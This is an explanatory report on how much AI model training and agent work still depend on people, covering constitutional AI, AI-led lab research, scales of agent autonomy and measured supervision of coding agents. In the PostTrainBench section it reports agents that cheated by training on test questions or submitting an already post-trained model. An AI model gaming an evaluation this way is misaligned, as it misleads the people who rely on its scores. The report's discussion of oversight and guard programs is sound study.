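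Companies once relied on large numbers of human ratings where software could not check an answer. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed how to replace many of these ratings. Their method, constitutional AI, starts with a written list of principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. Fine-tuning on the rewritten answers improves the model.

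That model then writes two answers to each request, and another model estimates the probability that each one better fits a given principle. A reward model is trained with these probabilities, such as 0.8 for the first answer, as labels instead of human ones.

Bai and colleagues used 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and 182,831 model-labelled comparisons about harmlessness. Sixteen short principles replaced human ratings for harm, and the researchers admitted that they had chosen them in a rather ad hoc way. The method drew one principle at random for each harmlessness comparison, so rewording a single principle could affect about one label in sixteen, or more than 11,000 labels.

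AI judges are now routine, as the style guides and safety judges in Microsoft's pipeline show. They have also begun to score how a model works. *Orchard* checks whether its coding agent has fixed a bug, and also uses a rubric to reward the agent for how well it verifies its work along the way. In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution, a long document that explains the reasons for its guidance. Claude models use it to write training examples and rank possible answers. Anthropic also asked Claude models to comment on the text, so AI has had some influence on the objective itself, but staff decided what to accept.

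A model can draft a rubric, and a company could use the draft without reading it. People would still set the objective indirectly, by choosing the model that wrote the rubric and telling it what the rubric was for. A training process also needs a standard for deciding that one objective is better than another, and better models do not obviously solve the problem of where that standard comes from. So far it has come from people, who either wrote it down or trained it into the model that acts as judge.

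### Who runs the process

A company also has to decide which experiments to try, prepare the data, start the runs, notice when something breaks and judge whether the result was worth the cost. Until recently, people did nearly all of this. AI now does a substantial part of it at the leading laboratories, though the published figures on its share measure different things.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes a set of metrics for the public, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To "lead" a task means to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The scale comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026). The index weights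 tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on ratings that Claude produced, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. Using Claude to help measure its own share of the work is not ideal, but moderate errors would not erase such a large rise.

In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude finds the fault in a broken pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use. This is typical of the work in the 26%. Soni reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, but Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part Anthropic measured.

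OpenAI's figures from November cover tasks that researchers gave to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The task lengths are based on estimates of human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success was highest, at 79%, for monitoring training runs, which includes some of the work that occupied staff at Microsoft and NVIDIA. It was only 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

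OpenAI's 46% is therefore the success rate on delegated tasks, not the share of its research that agents completed. If researchers delegated a tenth of their work, agents would have completed under 5% of the total. The kinds of task they delegated also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement could come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

Neither company's number measures how much faster the models improve as a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team had access to internal test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing and staff, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before,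 and tentatively attributed 80% of the speedup to AI assistance. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's finding on autonomy was more definite. According to Globaia's summary, the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

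Controlled tests give agents a whole research problem to work on alone. In a project at Anthropic, nine agents worked on the AI safety problem of how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and flattery, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In both cases, people had chosen the problem and the agents had a numerical score to improve.

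*PostTrainBench* (2026) comes closest to testing the full question. Ben Rank and colleagues gave coding agents a small pretrained model, one powerful chip and ten hours, and asked them to raise the model's score on a given test by any legitimate method. The agents found their own data, chose a training method and ran it. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers, but on one test of tool use an agent's model reached 89% and the developer's version 67%. The agents used models from early 2026 or before, so the 23.2% is surely out of date. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a model that someone else had already post-trained, which shows what can go wrong when nobody inspects a run that has produced a good score.

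People still set the direction, though it is less clear that they will remain better at this than AI systems. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, The Next Web reports. OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

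OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) states that, for now, people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But people with the authority to make these decisions may not have time to make them well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even employees outside the technical teams would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many employees now build tools to monitor the agents instead. A person may therefore approve a training decision after reading a summary that another model wrote.

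### Which dependence has weakened most

The need for human-made data has weakened most. It disappeared for board games in 2017, and in the later stages of language model training it has shrunk to problems, code and documents that people produced for other reasons. Pretraining still depends on human writing. Every language model described here either learned from a huge body of it or started from a model that had, and nobody has shown that a capable model can be trained without it.

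Human control of the process is changing fastest. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and a similar rise in the next six would make any statement about people's role in 2026 outdated. But so far Claude has mostly taken on carrying out work and diagnosing faults. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company has not reached the point where an AI designs and develops its own successor without people, and does not consider that outcome inevitable.

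Setting the objective is the part of training that has shifted least from people to models. Models now apply standards to millions of answers that no person will read, and they can help write those standards, but people chose or approved the rule, test or set of principles that each of the systems described above learned to satisfy. Even a laboratory that automated every experiment would have to tell its agents what counts as a better model.

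## What it means for an AI system to act on its own

A finished AI system can run with a person approving every step or with nobody watching, no matter how much of its training was done by AI. How independently it runs is usually called its autonomy. But researchers have used that word for two quite different properties, and an AI agent can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

### Two definitions that disagree

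In *Intelligent Agents*, part of the best-known textbook on AI, Russell and Norvig (1995) define a system as autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines what it does. They give the example of a clock whose manufacturer somehow knew that the owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment. The clock would show the correct time on arrival, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer.

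A later edition of the same chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, describes an agent as lacking autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge "rather than on its own percepts", which are what it senses. Its example is a female sphex wasp that drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check it, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of repetitions. She responds to where the caterpillar is but never learns that the plan is failing, so autonomy in this sense takes more than reacting to one's surroundings.

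In robotics, autonomy usually means the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, and much of computer science uses the word the same way. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines autonomous agents as those that can act without the intervention of humans or other systems. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, calls an agent autonomous if it acts without human intervention and semi-autonomous if it has a human in the loop. Neither definition requires learning, and Wooldridge points out that in some applications learning is undesirable.

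Russell and Norvig acknowledge in a footnote that "autonomous" has also come to mean "not under the immediate control of a human", as in "autonomous land vehicle", and say that they are using the word in a stronger sense.

The coding agent that repairs tests overnight is highly autonomous by the robotics definition, because it may take dozens of steps while the programmer sleeps. By the textbook definition it has little autonomy, because its weights were final before it started and they determine how it will respond to any error message. Russell and Norvig discuss an imaginary agent that looks up each action in a complete table of possible situations, and they say it has no autonomy because everything is built in. A model with fixed weights is far more compact than such a table, but it is also a complete mapping from inputs to outputs that exists before the work begins.

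The coding agent's rating is low because it can make the same mistake tomorrow, but it is above zero because tonight's test results strongly affect what it does tonight. The low rating also assumes that knowledge gained in training counts as built-in, even though no designer wrote it into the weights. The speech recogniser that adapts to its owner's voice gets the reverse ratings, because its experience keeps changing how it works but it does nothing until somebody speaks.

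This explains much of the confusion between acting alone and learning alone. A reader who knows the textbook definition could easily take a company's "autonomous agent" to be one that teaches itself while in use. Specialists also use the word differently. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites one author who reserves "autonomous" for AI that learns from its environment, and two others who use it for a vehicle that needs no driver. Philosophers often use it in a third sense, to mean self-government.

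It is clearer to use "adaptiveness" for learning in use and "runtime autonomy" for the extent to which a system acts without human involvement while it runs. Runtime autonomy implies nothing about consciousness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats it as a fact about engineering and deployment.

### Older scales of automation

Engineers were classifying machines by how much they involve people long before language models. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. Higher up, the computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest level, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

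Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this idea in 2000. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which could have its own level of automation. An air traffic system could collect and sort radar data automatically but leave every decision to a controller.

The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published levels of driving automation from 0 to 5 since 2014. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3 the driver can stop supervising but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver under limited conditions, such as within one city, and a level 5 car needs none anywhere. Levels 4 and 5 therefore differ in where the car can drive itself, not in how much the driver is involved.

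In the 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rated unmanned vehicles on three separate axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and independence from people. A robot vacuum cleaner would rate high on independence but low on the other two, because cleaning a flat floor is an easy mission in an easy environment.

### Five roles for the user

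The most detailed scale for current AI agents is based on what the user does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It illustrates five levels with one example, in which a user asks an agent how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has a model that can operate a computer, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents. The model, tools and request are the same at every level.

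At level 1 the user is an **operator** and does the planning. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries, and when the user finds a report, the agent summarises it if the user clicks a button. When the user opens a code editor to chart some data, the agent offers to complete lines of code. The agent acts only when the user has requested or approved the action.

At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over the agent's work at any time.

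At level 3, the user is a **consultant**, and the agent does most of the planning and the work. It asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit its work or take over directly.

The **approver** at level 4 has less to do. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments and turns to the user only when it is stuck, for example because it needs a database password, or when it is about to do something consequential. A level 3 agent might ask what the final report should look like, whereas a level 4 agent picks a bullet-point format and asks only for a yes or no.

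At level 5, the user is an **observer**. The agent gets past obstacles without help and delivers a finished report with code and charts. The user can read its activity log and shut it down with an emergency switch, but cannot otherwise influence it.

Because only the user's role changes, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. In Claude Code, for example, the same model can wait for approval of every edit during the day and work through the night. The overnight job is closest to level 4, because the model still has to pause at some actions until the programmer responds.

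Autonomy is only partly separate from capability. Developers can let a weak agent work alone on a hard task, but it will probably fail. Capability also affects the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy. An evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent succeeds. The help it needed determines its level. An agent that never asks for help could therefore get a low level just because it is bad at the tasks.

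The "user" in this scale can also be another AI agent. A subordinate agent that checks every step with a supervising agent ranks low, even when no person is involved. To judge how much people steer the work, one has to look at the two agents together.

### Autonomy and agency

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, though some writers use the terms interchangeably. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where "intention" loosely means whatever prompts an action. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency because it can do so little, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background and handles thousands of calculations unsupervised. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for its user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

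The example mostly concerns the number of tools an agent has, which not everyone would call agency. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to act purposefully in pursuit of goals, and uses "action space" for the tools, permissions and systems within an agent's reach. Whichever term is used, developers can separately limit an agent's tools and make it ask for approval more often.

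### Following a policy and making one

People can also influence an agent's work by deciding in advance what it will do. Foster places systems on a continuum from "fixed procedure" through "parameterized policy" and "planner or synthesizer" to "open-ended policy generation". Each step leaves more of the behaviour undetermined until runtime.

Watering a garden can illustrate all four. A timer that opens a valve at six every morning follows a fixed procedure. A controller that waters the beds whenever the soil is drier than a limit set by the owner uses a parameterised policy. A planner could work out a new schedule each day from the weather forecast, the water level in the tank and an engineer's description of what each valve does. An agent built on a language model might be asked only to keep the garden alive for two weeks. It could discover that the tank is leaking, look up the manual and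 message a neighbour for help, though nobody had listed any of these as options.

Classical planners and the newer language-model agents both produce plans that no one wrote in advance. Engineers give a classical planner a model of the world that lists the possible states, the available actions and what each action does, and the planner searches within it for a plan. A language-model agent has no such complete model, so it has to work out during the task which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether the tool's effects are reversible.

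People can inspect and test a fixed policy before anyone uses it. With open-ended generation, the policy does not exist until the agent has a goal, so until then people can test only the system that will generate it. An agent that generates its own policy can still depend on its user, for example if it needs approval before carrying out its plan.

### Four test cases

A thermostat turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is not. Wooldridge counts it as a simple agent. It can run all winter in an empty house, so it has high runtime autonomy, but it never learns. Poole and Mackworth's textbook, in *Designing Agents*, uses it as an example of an agent that works well only in the environment its designer intended, perhaps after a lot of design work. On Foster's continuum it follows a parameterised policy, because the owner sets the temperature. Calling a thermostat highly autonomous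 may seem odd, mainly because it can do so little.

A **Kubernetes operator**, a program that keeps a group of servers in a specified state, does a more complicated job with about as much independence. If a server fails for a reason the developer did not foresee, the operator may keep applying the same corrections without success. A coding agent in its place could read the error logs and try something new, which might fix the fault or make it worse.

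In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for a test. The spacecraft was nearly 100 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal took more than five minutes each way. Mission staff supplied goals, and the program planned the actions and carried them out. A bug stalled the first run and engineers on the ground had to step in, so they had given the program more independence than it had reliability. Foster groups autonomous spacecraft with systems that follow predefined policies, but also says that Remote Agent synthesised its own plans. These claims are compatible if the first refers to the description of the spacecraft that engineers wrote, and the second to the new plans the program made from it.

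A **chatbot that acts only when asked** is nearly the opposite of the thermostat. It can write a research plan that nobody has thought of, but then it does nothing until the next message. Feng and colleagues put chatbot-style tools such as ChatGPT Canvas at level 1. Foster does not count a language model without memory as an agent, because it pursues no goal from one exchange to the next. A chatbot's answers may be far more original than anything a Kubernetes operator does, but it has much less runtime autonomy.

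| System | Learns while in use | Runs without a person | Where its course of action comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | For months | Fixed rules and the owner's temperature setting |
| Kubernetes operator | No | For months | A developer's policy and an engineer's target state |
| Remote Agent | No | For hours at a time in the test | Its own plans, based on engineers' description of the spacecraft |
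| Chatbot | No, if its weights are fixed | No | Generated for each request |
| Overnight coding agent | No, apart from any saved notes | For hours | Generated and revised during the task |

Four of these five systems can run without a person, and none of them learns in the sense of changing its own weights or rules.

### Whether one scale is enough

Any single scale of autonomy can be criticised for combining several properties that can vary separately. The same change to an agent can even raise it on one current scale and lower it on another. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but the study puts them at only level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale from Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), because they cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. Level 3 requires an agent to decide for itself when to return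 control to a person. If engineers trained these agents to ask for help at the right moments, the agents would move up Mirsky's scale, but asking more often would tend to move them down the scale of Feng and colleagues.

An agent may also have a lot of freedom to choose its tasks but little authority to affect anything outside its computer. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts an overnight session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It picks its own task from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. But its policy allows only inspection, reports, new tools and reversible local maintenance, and rules out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

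In 1999, Huber proposed four separate measures of autonomy in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, one each for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities. Each measure counts the layers of processing on the shortest route from an outside influence to that part of the agent. If the count is zero, outsiders can change that part directly. An agent could therefore have beliefs that are easy for outsiders to change but goals that are very hard to change.

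Defenders of a single scale can reply that it is useful precisely because it leaves things out. Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools and environment constant so that a developer can concentrate on the user's role. Other measurements can then fill in the rest. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), which covers agents for chemistry, suggests reporting an intervention rate next to the level:

R = (number of points where a person must step in) / (number of consequential decisions)

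Suppose two agents have the same level and each makes 200 consequential decisions. If one has to stop for a person 4 times and the other 40 times, their rates are 0.02 and 0.20 stops per decision. A second figure gives the share of trials in which an agent completes a whole cycle of work. Without it, a system that people rarely interrupt but that often fails would look better than it is.

The reply works well for comparing versions of one agent, where most things stay the same, but less well for comparing different products. The intervention rate depends on what counts as a decision, and it does not reveal whether the person read anything before approving. Even the user's role has more than one part. An agent could ask its user nothing and still let the user take over at any moment, and none of the five levels describes that arrangement.

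### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building systems at the top of the scale, because risks to people increase as users hand over control. They define five levels of their own, based on how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model only produces output. At the second, it chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and whether to continue. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

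The last step matters most to Mitchell and colleagues' argument. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a security hole they never anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues also expect small errors to build up over many steps, and private information to leak more easily when an agent is connected to many services. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy but many foreseeable harms, and they prefer agents that people keep some control over.

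In 1980, American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found that the alarm was false.

The general direction of the argument is plausible, because every unsupervised step removes a chance to catch a mistake. Its strength is harder to judge, because Mitchell and colleagues did not measure how often agents at different levels of autonomy cause harm. They examined 14 values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency, by reviewing research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports. They also found that some benefits, including efficiency and assistance to users, can grow with autonomy, so "no clear benefit" seems too strong. The missile example is good evidence for human checks on irreversible decisions, but it is less relevant to a coding agent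 whose changes are held for review in the morning.

It is also unclear which systems they oppose. Any coding agent that writes and runs a new program reaches the top level in their table, even with a programmer watching. Elsewhere they limit full autonomy to code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent confined to a copy of one project. Adewumi and colleagues, who support their position, define a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Whether such systems exist yet depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues already list two systems at level 5, including Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft.

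Some supporters of full autonomy expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. Other supporters think human involvement slows progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that without it, people would have no meaningful contribution to make. That is a reason to keep people involved even when they slow progress, but it does not show that their involvement makes the results safer.

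Feng and colleagues offer a narrower defence of level 5 agents. They accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but see two possible exceptions. One is when the material is so complex that a user who intervenes introduces errors the agent would have avoided. The other is when the agent works in a sealed simulation, where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. They also warn that people who approve a level 4 agent's actions can lose interest and agree to everything. If a level 4 agent can do something dangerous after one careless click, it is hardly safer than a level 5 agent.

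The two sides are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest. Adewumi and colleagues do not oppose autonomous AI in general, and they let developers and others involved decide what oversight each use requires.

Foster's work offers a more technical answer to the worry about code that agents write for themselves. Engineers can put a small, trusted program between the agent and the world that blocks forbidden actions, whatever code the agent writes, instead of trying to prove that the agent will never choose a harmful action. An agent could then work for hours without a person and still be unable to spend money or delete a database. This protection works only if the agent finds no way around the program and people have thought to forbid the right actions.

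## How a trained model carries out a task on its own

A coding agent works through the night by repeating a short cycle in which the model writes text and the harness acts on it.

### One round of the loop

The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read in this call. For a coding agent, the context usually contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a record of the run so far. The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything the harness leaves out cannot affect the next action.

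The model then writes its output, which may include some reasoning and a request to use a tool. The request, for example to run the project's tests, is only text at this point.

Next, the harness checks the request against the deployment's permissions. It may run the action, refuse it, or wait for a person's approval. If it runs the action, it adds the request and the result, such as a file's contents or an error message, to the context and calls the model again.

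The loop usually ends when the model's output contains no tool request, and the harness treats that output as the final answer. The harness can also end the run at a limit on steps, time or cost, and the user can interrupt it. None of these guarantees that the task is finished, because the model can mistakenly give a final answer too early.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, treat this feedback from the environment as what separates an agent from a single call to a model, or from a script that never revises its behaviour. A standard formula from reinforcement learning describes the model's part in it:

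a_t ~ π_θ(· | h_t)

Here t counts the rounds and h_t is the history, meaning the context at round t. The letter θ stands for the model's weights. The policy π_θ gives a probability to every output the model could write after reading that history, and the dot stands for all those possible outputs. The sign ~ means that the software draws the action a_t from those probabilities, so two runs of the same task can take different courses. Once the harness has executed the action and received a result o_t, the history grows:

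h_{t+1} = h_t + a_t + o_t

The plus signs mean adding text to the end. The history has a subscript t because it changes every round, whereas θ has none because the weights stay the same.

The history cannot grow forever, because every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once. As a run approaches the limit, the harness has to shorten the history, for example by replacing old results with a summary. If the summary omits a detail, the model can no longer use that detail unless it looks it up again.

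### A repair in six rounds

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. Under the actual rule, years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so February had 28 days in 1900 and 29 in 2000. A programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test.

| Round | Action the model requests | Result the harness adds to the context | Project files |
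|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One failure: February 1900 should have 28 days but has 29 | Unchanged |
| 2 | Open the file with the function | The code, which checks only whether the year divides by 4 | Unchanged |
| 3 | Exclude years that divide by 100 | Confirmation of the edit | Changed |
| 4 | Run the tests | 1900 passes, but February 2000 now has 28 days instead of 29 | Unchanged |
| 5 | Allow years that divide by 400 | Confirmation of the edit | Changed |
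| 6 | Run the tests | All tests pass | Unchanged |

The model then writes a short summary with no tool request, and the loop ends. The context grew in all six rounds and the files changed in two, but the weights did not change.

The first edit broke a case that had worked before. The agent recovered because the project had a test for the year 2000, and that test's failure appeared in the context. Without that test, every check would have passed in round 4, and the agent would probably have stopped and reported success with the function still wrong.

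### Why long runs are hard

An overnight job may take hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate adds up. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of finishing n steps without an error is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% for 69 steps, 37% for 100, and below 1% for 500.

This assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, which is too harsh. Let r be the share of mistakes that it notices and corrects before they do lasting damage. Only the rest can ruin the task, so

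P(success) = (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))ⁿ

| Share of mistakes corrected | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Correcting nine mistakes in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. If an agent makes one mistake per 100 steps on average, its chance of success then falls to 37% at about 1,000 steps instead of about 100. Corrections take extra steps, but at this error rate they lengthen the run very little. Better checks can therefore make long runs possible even if the model makes mistakes just as often.

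In practice, some mistakes cannot be reversed. An agent can undo an edit to a file but cannot unsend an email, so noticing a mistaken email afterwards does not help much. Mistakes also depend on each other. If the model misreads the request, later steps will build on the misreading, and any tests it writes for itself may well pass because they share it.

### How much autonomy people give agents

The loop allows an agent to run for hours, but people may not let it. Some of the best public data on what they do come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. They timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, it had a question or the user interrupted it. The second is Anthropic's public interface for programmers (API),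 through which other companies' agents use the model. The researchers could not link separate API requests into sessions, so they took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude classify them.

The median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious jobs.

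After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The company offers two possible explanations, that the number of users doubled by mid-February and that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The researchers acknowledge that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, with no more human involvement.

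People also supervised differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. Users who let the agent run have to interrupt it when it goes wrong, which users who approve every edit have little need to do. Anthropic therefore interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than a sign that they have stopped.

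That is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. People who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so part of the rise could come from users changing a setting they never liked. And experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

Claude also limits its own independence by stopping to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval before acting. These figures do not show whether it asked at the right moments.

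In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest work to 67% for the most complex. The 73% is best treated as an upper limit, because when the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes reported a human who was not there but was nearly always right when it reported none. However, a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see them.

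The sample is also limited to one company's models, and it gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents. The researchers could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

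A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average, sometimes more than 100. It took about 8 actions per turn when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The amount of independent work also varied with the user's expertise. Prompts from experts in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for novices. The difference was smaller after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, but each step up a five-point scale of expertise still went with 9% more actions. Experts may leave fewer gaps in their instructions, so the agent can do more before it needs another instruction. But a model rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely people wrote their instructions.

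The Claude Code figures in both studies cover interactive use, in which a person sends prompts. Anthropic notes that it left out non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity. A scheduled overnight repair would probably fall outside these figures, so they likely understate how much unsupervised work agents do.

### Task length and running time

Reports that AI agents can handle "week-long tasks" are based on the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. These reports can therefore be consistent with a median turn of 45 seconds, which is a different measurement.

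METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from test runs. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the usual form of that curve, the chance of success depends on the human time T:

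P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

H is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when T equals H, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays METR's summary of publicly available models in May 2026, which put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours and the 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours. These figures imply a β of about 2/3. An agent with an even chance of finishing a 12-hour task therefore reaches 80% success, still a fairly weak standard of reliability, only on tasks about an eighth as long.

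This curve is flatter than a constant error rate would produce. If each additional hour of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly 4 hours, not 1.5. Random mistakes therefore explain only some of the failures, and some tasks are beyond a model regardless of their length. METR found this with GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

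The estimates have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of hard tasks. It enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more, and by May it considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable (METR, 2026).

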